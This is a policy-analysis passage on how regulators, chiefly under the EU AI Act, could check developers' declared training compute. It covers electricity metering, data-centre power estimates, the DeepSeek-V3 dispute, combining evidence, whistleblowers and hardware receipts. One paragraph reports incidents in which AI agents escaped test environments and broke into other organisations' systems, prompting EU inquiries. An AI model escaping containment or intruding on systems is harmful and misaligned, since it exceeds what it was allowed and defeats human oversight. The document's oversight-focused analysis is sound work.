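Electricity use can confirm that chips were running. At a site with 10,000 H100s drawing 14 MW, a run of 10^25 FLOP accounts for a month's electricity. If the owner declared a quarter of that compute and said the chips were otherwise idle, the metered electricity use would be too high to match the claim.

The same run would barely show in the power use of the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts SpaceX's Colossus 2 at about 946 MW. At that rate, the site would use 9.8 GWh in about ten hours, and the energy for a run of 10^26 FLOP in just over four days. Both times are slightly too long, because the 946 MW excludes cooling. Colossus 2 was the largest site in September 2026, but by November it had been overtaken by a data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon operates for Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW.

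Over 90 days, a site running at 1,037 MW would use about 2,240 GWh. A 10^25 FLOP training run on H100s would account for 0.4% of that, less than the error of a meter accurate to 1%. That share will keep shrinking as data centres grow. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Without a meter reading, an outsider has to estimate a site's power from satellite images, planning permits and company statements. Epoch AI says its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which corresponds to k = 1.5. Including the errors in power per chip and utilisation gives k = 2.1 for the computation a site could perform. This is an estimate of capacity, so it overstates actual use if some chips are idle.

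These estimates also change as new evidence appears. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lowered the estimated power of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from 184 to 170 MW. The estimated number of Ascend 910C chips, Huawei's alternative to Nvidia's, fell from 118,000 to 104,700. These corrections of about 10% are small compared with the other errors in the calculation.

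Horinger also shows how much the type of chip matters. Epoch AI now estimates that it has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, which works out to about 2.1 kW per H100 equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts this capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, which implies that Colossus 2 needs only about 0.8 kW per H100 equivalent. Some of the difference may come from how the two power figures treat cooling, but a regulator that used one conversion for both sites could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

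Even for a known chip, there is no simple conversion from power use to number of operations. Baker and colleagues explain that the power a chip draws depends on its clock speed, the number format, its temperature and how much data it moves to and from memory. Raising the clock speed increases power use proportionally more than it increases the number of operations. They consider a meter more useful for counting the hours a chip was active than for measuring its operations. An inspector would also have to check for hidden cables and generators that bypass the meter.

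The AI Act requires developers to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model", which would avoid the problem of shared sites because the figure covers a single model. Erben and colleagues suggest using this figure to calculate chip-hours and comparing the result with the declared compute. If a developer reported 40 GWh and 10^25 FLOP for a model trained on H100s, the energy would be about four times what a regulator would expect for that much compute. But the developer supplies both figures, and if it doesn't know the energy consumption, Annex XI of the Act lets it base that figure on the computing resources it used. The two figures would then agree even if both were false.

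### What regulators can use in 2026

Most of these methods are still proposals. In the EU, the Commission can ask for a developer's technical documentation, including training time, but the AI Act doesn't require cloud companies to report their customers' training runs.

Heim and colleagues describe an EU directive that requires data centres to report their energy use if they have at least 500 kW of computing equipment, enough for roughly 400 H100s. A site that small would need about two years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold is low enough to cover sites that could reach that total sooner. Operators report energy use for the whole site rather than for each model.

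The United States briefly went further. Biden's order required reports of large clusters, and it also required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those who trained very large models. The Department of Commerce proposed detailed rules in early 2024, about a year before President Trump rescinded the order.

Regulators can already use Epoch AI's satellite database without anyone's permission. But it mainly covers sites planned to reach at least 100 MW, which is far larger than a developer needs to cross either threshold.

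Inspectors could already visit data centres and count chips if the owners or their governments let them in. Tracking devices on chips and secure power sensors are further from being ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of development, and Baker and colleagues said in 2025 that many of the technologies had not yet been built or rigorously tested.

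## How should the evidence be combined into a finding?

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 and said it had trained the model with less than a tenth of the chip time Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B. Some people doubted this. DeepSeek had published the weights and the inputs to both compute formulas, so the dispute is a good test of how much a regulator can conclude from such evidence.

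### The DeepSeek-V3 dispute

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800. It also gives the 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens used earlier to calculate a total of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Pre-training took 2.664 million of the chip-hours, and most of the rest went into teaching the model to handle longer texts. All the training would have taken about 57 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips.

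An H800 has the same peak speed as an H100 for 16-bit numbers, so at full speed the chips would have performed 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in the declared hours. The implied utilisation is 33%, a little below what Meta reported for Llama 3.1. But DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast. Utilisation was only 17% when measured against the 8-bit peak. An auditor who expected 40% of the 8-bit peak would calculate 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP from the same hours, 2.4 times the total from the simple formula.

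*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions the doubts about DeepSeek's numbers without saying who raised them. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, was one prominent doubter. He told CNBC in January 2025 that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which it couldn't discuss because of US export controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips of that generation, but its count included slower versions made for the Chinese market. It treated DeepSeek's published cost of about $5.6 million as the cost of one training run, and only a small part of the company's spending.

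Even if DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, that wouldn't refute its figure of 2.788 million chip-hours for this run. That many chips could supply those hours in little more than two days, and DeepSeek could have used them for other models and for research. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. For the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final training runs made up only 10% to 23% of spending on research and development compute, so a developer should own or rent far more computing power than its final runs need. The chip count can't confirm the figure either, since 50,000 H100s running for 57 days at 40% utilisation could have performed almost 10^26 operations, far more than the reported run needed.

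*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) makes an outside recalculation of 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, and calls the agreement with DeepSeek's declared figures remarkably good. This agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because the calculation takes the model size from DeepSeek and the token count from a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, applied to all 671 billion parameters. For GLM-5, the same rule would give only about half the tokens that Zhipu AI reported. The conversion to hours also implies that the chips ran at about a third of their 16-bit peak, as DeepSeek's own figures do. The calculation shows that the declared numbers are possible, but a developer could have made up other numbers that were equally possible.

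The public weights are more useful. With 37 billion active parameters, DeepSeek-V3 would have needed 45 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That is more tokens than any developer in the tracker had reported. An inspector could therefore conclude, without trusting DeepSeek's token count, that the model was probably below the threshold.

Benchmark scores, by contrast, suggest far more compute. DeepSeek reports 59.1% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, which corresponds to 3 × 10^26 FLOP on the 12-point line fitted earlier. That is about 90 times the total from the simple formula, and correcting for half a year of sixfold annual progress still leaves a 37-fold gap. DeepSeek has a good explanation, because it trained efficiently and taught V3 to imitate the reasoning of its R1 models, which raises scores on such tests. But a regulator using only this check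 would have flagged the declaration, probably wrongly.

### What agreement between declared figures can prove

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* reports a rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. Multiplying that rate by the 14.8 trillion training tokens gives 2.664 million chip-hours, exactly the declared figure for pre-training. The match adds no evidence that the declared figure is accurate, because the rate is just the declared hours divided by the tokens.

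Agreement among declared figures is evidence of honesty only if honest figures are more likely to agree than dishonest ones. But a careful liar can scale the tokens and the chip-hours down together, as in the earlier Llama example, so the regulator can't use agreement to tell that developer from an honest one, however many declared quantities it compares.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. Erben and colleagues propose a concordance test that would treat a more than tenfold gap between a provider's two totals, or a conflict with its other information, as evidence of non-compliance. They consider the test highly feasible because the AI Act already lets the Commission demand the documents, but they acknowledge that it can't detect fraudulent reporting. Direct verification would require the regulator, or a third party it trusts, to have access to the hardware.

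DeepSeek-V3 easily passes a tenfold limit. Its two totals differ by a factor of 1.2 if we assume the chips ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak, and by 2.4 if we use the 8-bit peak instead. If the Commission's own Model H is the Meta model it resembles, it would only just pass, even though its totals may be honest. A tenfold limit therefore seems about right for an accusation, but it is far too generous for deciding when to ask a question. Honest totals usually agree within a factor of 2, so a regulator could reasonably ask a provider to explain a threefold gap.

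### Adding a weak check to a strong one

Suppose a regulator also has evidence that the developer didn't write. If two estimates have independent errors, the best way to combine them is to average their logarithms, giving more weight to the more precise one. The error factor of the result, k, follows from

1 / log(k)² = 1 / log(k_1)² + 1 / log(k_2)²

With k_1 = 2 for a hardware record and k_2 = 10 for a model check, the combined k is 1.94 and the record gets 92% of the weight. If the record gives an estimate of 10^25 FLOP and the check gives 5 × 10^25, the combined estimate is only 1.14 × 10^25.

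| Evidence added to a record with k = 2 | Combined k | Detectable understatement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2.9x |
| Check with k = 10 | 1.94 | 2.7x |
| Check with k = 5 | 1.89 | 2.6x |
| Check with k = 3 | 1.80 | 2.4x |
| Another record with k = 2 | 1.63 | 2.1x |

So a model check hardly improves the precision of a good record, but it is useful because it doesn't depend on that record. The record's k of 2 describes honest errors, such as a wrong guess about utilisation, and assumes the record is genuine and complete. If the developer has forged the record or left out a second cloud company, the true total could be any amount higher, and the model check may be the only sign of the missing compute.

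For example, suppose a record with k = 2 puts a model's training compute at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and a benchmark check with k = 5 puts it at ten times that. Ordinary errors would rarely produce such a gap. If the developer falsified the record, and the true total is equally likely, on a logarithmic scale, to be anywhere from one to a hundred times the false one, the gap is about six times as likely as it would be with an honest record. If 2% of developers falsify their records, the gap raises the probability that this developer did to about 11%. That easily justifies asking for more evidence, but the developer is still probably honest.

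Averaging the two figures would be a mistake here, because the result, 1.1 × 10^25, would be wrong whichever figure is correct. When two sources disagree by much more than their errors allow, the regulator should find out which is wrong before combining them.

### Errors that two sources share

The formula fails if the same mistake affects both sources. For chip-hours, with k = 1.7, and electricity for a known type of chip, with k = 1.8, it gives a combined k of 1.5. But the regulator has to guess the utilisation to convert either record into operations, and if that guess is too high, both estimates are too high. The combined k therefore stays at about 1.7. A regulator that set its limit at 1.5 would wrongly flag about one honest developer in ten, twice the intended rate.

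Model checks share errors too. An inspector with the weights and a tester with API access would both assume a typical number of training tokens. If the developer used twice as many, both would estimate half the true compute, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

Even a small overlap between the errors of two sources can make the weaker source useless. Correlation measures how closely two errors move together. It is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that rise and fall in exact proportion. In the example with k = 2 and k = 10, a correlation of 0.3 means that the model check adds no precision. Averaging many checks doesn't remove an error they share. With ten checks, each with k = 3 and a correlation of 0.5 between any two, the combined k is 2.3, compared with 1.4 if their errors were independent.

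### Bracketing the true value

A regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by estimating upper and lower limits instead of an average. The chips a developer could have used set a ceiling on its training compute. The parameter count and a low assumed number of tokens give a floor. If each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is at most a 10% chance that the true total lies outside them, even if the two errors are related.

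For DeepSeek-V3, assuming 7 trillion training tokens, which would be unusually few, gives a floor of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Assuming 50,000 H100s ran for 57 days at 60% of their 16-bit peak gives a ceiling of about 1.5 × 10^26. That range is too wide to show whether the model is above the European threshold of 10^25. But if an independent record confirmed the 2.788 million chip-hours, the model would fall below the threshold whatever its exact token count. Even at half the 8-bit peak, three times the utilisation that DeepSeek's figures imply, the chips would have performed just under 10^25 operations.

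The most useful result is a floor above the ceiling, where the estimated minimum compute for training the model exceeds the most that the declared chips could have supplied. Suppose a developer declares that it had 1,000 H100s for six months. At 60% utilisation, they could have performed at most about 9.4 × 10^24 operations. If the developer's model has 300 billion active parameters, training on just 7 trillion tokens would have taken 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Either the developer used remarkably little text or it used chips that it hasn't declared. The regulator can ask which, and can specify the records that would settle it.

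### A procedure in stages

The cheapest checks are the least precise, so they should come first, when a mistake means only that an honest developer has to answer a letter. The table shows how a procedure could fit the powers that the AI Act gives the Commission.

| Stage | Evidence | What it can justify | Power in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Parameter count, API tests, benchmark scores, public hardware data | Questions to the provider | None needed for public models |
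| Request | Both compute totals with their inputs, separate figures for each kind of compute, training logs, chip-hours, bills | Clearing the provider, or looking further | Article 91 |
| Examination | The model itself, and checkpoints with a training transcript if they exist | A finding that the declared total is too low | Article 92 |
| Classification | Evidence that the model is above the threshold or has equivalent capabilities | The duties for models with systemic risk | Article 52 |
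| Penalty | Evidence that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | A fine | Article 101 |

In the earlier example of 100 honest developers and two that understate their compute, triage with a benchmark check flags, on average, five honest developers and, if the understatements are 11-fold, 1.6 dishonest ones. The regulator then asks every flagged developer for billing records. With k = 2 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, this second stage leaves an average of only 0.25 honest developers under suspicion, along with nearly all of the 1.6 dishonest ones. The share of flagged developers who are dishonest rises from a quarter after triage to about 86%.

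The regulator may have only total bills, which show what the developer spent on all its models combined. In that case k is about 5, and 1.3 dishonest developers would remain alongside the 0.25 honest ones. That is still good, but it depends on the bills being genuine and on their errors being independent of the benchmark check's errors. For example, a developer that honestly leaves out the compute for soft labels could have both surprisingly high scores and surprisingly large bills.

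Triage misses some dishonest developers, so the regulator should request records from a few randomly chosen unflagged developers as well. This would also show roughly how common false declarations are.

When the Commission sends a provider an Article 91 request, the provider must answer. Without a request, a provider that stays silent about a large model has put no figure in writing, so there is no false statement to prove. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for ignoring the request or giving inaccurate, incomplete or misleading information. For a company with more than €500 million in turnover, 3% is the larger sum.

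If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, which lets it request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. This access suits the checks in the weights and API sections, but it does not cover data centres. To inspect chips or meters, the Commission would need the owner's cooperation or help from another authority.

Classification requires less proof than a fine. Erben and colleagues note that the Commission could classify a model as posing systemic risk if it suspects that the provider has failed to comply. It would have to show that the model meets the criteria, but not that anyone lied. If a capable model's compute might be anywhere between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the Commission would do better to argue from the model's capabilities than to take a year to narrow the range. The Commission can impose a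 fine only if it establishes an intentional or negligent breach, and no estimate of compute can show what the provider knew.

### How the Commission has used its powers

Until its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the Commission relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but that Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine a company just for refusing to answer a request.

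The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests on 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report from October, says that the recipients included Chinese companies and that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. It links that number to safety measures, whereas Mondaq's more detailed account links it to copyright.

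A second round of questions followed several incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission approached OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen says in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (9 November 2026) that the Commission had sent both companies further questions the previous Friday. She adds that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

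By December, Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute. The AI Office has shown that it will use Article 91, but it has not publicly tested a declared compute figure.

The AI Office also has many other duties. When the Commission set it up in 2024, the plan was for about 140 staff to cover everything from research policy to enforcement. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 77 models above the European threshold by the end of 2026, and others just below it might also need checking. Virkkunen has pointed to advice from a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab48, and some of them could help design and interpret the checks. An office of that size seems able to run benchmarks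 on every new model, but not to audit every provider's training logs.

Timing limits the Commission too. Providers of models that came onto the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024, so if DeepSeek offered it in the EU before the August 2025 cutoff, the Commission could not enforce these duties for that model until August 2027.

Other companies may also bring evidence. A business that builds on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office that the provider has broken the rules, and Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint can lead to a formal inquiry. These businesses have reason to care about the original model's compute, which helps determine whether their modifications make them providers.

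### Whistleblowers

Outside checks leave training compute uncertain by a factor of five, but an employee who has seen the real training logs can quickly resolve that uncertainty. The employee may also know whether a manager ordered the change to the figures, and a fine requires that kind of evidence.

Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues want secure channels for anonymous reports, open to employees of both cloud companies and AI developers, and leave the regulator to decide whether the existing protection is enough. The AI Office opened a channel for confidential reports in November 2025. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work, because that depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

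A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If n people know about a false declaration and each has an independent chance p of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 100 people know that a report is false and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With five people it is 5%. A large training run involves many people, but few need to know what the company told the regulator. An engineer who knows that the run used 36 trillion tokens may never see that the company declared 15 trillion. Publishing declared totals, or at least showing them to the technical staff, would let more people spot a false one.

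The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that people decide independently whether to speak up. Colleagues may all stay silent out of loyalty to the company or fear of losing valuable shares, so silence is poor evidence that a declaration is true. Interviews with staff could help, since people who have invented a story may contradict each other, though Baker and colleagues note that some might lie undetected.

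### Receipts from the hardware

Triage would matter much less if the chips produced a trustworthy record of what they had computed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small second processor. This processor would monitor the data and instructions going to and from the chip and sign statements about the chip's work with a secret key. Trying to open the case would erase the key.

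Thousands of these devices could combine their records into a single statement, for example that a developer trained a given model with less than 10^25 FLOP. The regulator would learn that the statement was true without seeing the exact total, the data or the code. The devices could also certify that nobody had trained any model above the threshold on a particular set of chips. The regulator would no longer need to guess the utilisation or the number of tokens.

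Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they say several technical problems remain and early versions may be less secure. A cheaper starting point is confidential computing, which some chips already support. In April 2025, when they wrote, it did not work for jobs spread over several chips, and a large training run uses thousands. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would remove that limit.

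In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of these devices in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed basic components as open problems. The table summarises their assessment of the main options.

| Source of evidence | What it could reveal | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | False figures, and who knew about them | Ready to implement, though effectiveness is unclear |
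| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other or the records | Simple and with precedents, though people can lie |
| Power sensors, with repeats of selected work | Whether the declared jobs explain all the activity | Technical problems unsolved, and needs computers that both sides trust |
| Devices that read the traffic between chips | Whether the chips ran only the declared job | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
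| Security features inside the chips | The work each chip performed, with the smallest margin of error | Security problems unsolved, and some chips may need replacing |

Until such receipts exist, a regulator has to rely on compute accounting to check whether the declared jobs explain all the chip-hours. To make this easier, Scher and Thiergart suggest that a developer could divide part of its data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. These groups could still serve customers efficiently, because answering users' questions produces only a little text. They couldn't take part in a large training run, which requires many chips to exchange large amounts of data.

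In the earlier example, a developer's H100s have been busy for 20 million chip-hours, and a declared model at 10^25 FLOP explains 7 million of them. If restricted groups account for another 10 million, 3 million are left. At 40% utilisation, those hours could supply 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the developer can't have secretly trained a separate model above the European threshold. It could still have used 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP for the model it declared at 10^25. This kind of accounting is better at ruling out a hidden model than at confirming the total for a known one.

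Even a perfect record of compute from the chips would leave some disputes open. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says it is unclear how important it will be to make guarantees about work other than pre-training, which now includes a good deal of reasoning training and synthetic data generation. A chip could certify how many operations went into generating practice answers or soft labels, but the regulator would still have to decide which of those operations count under the law.
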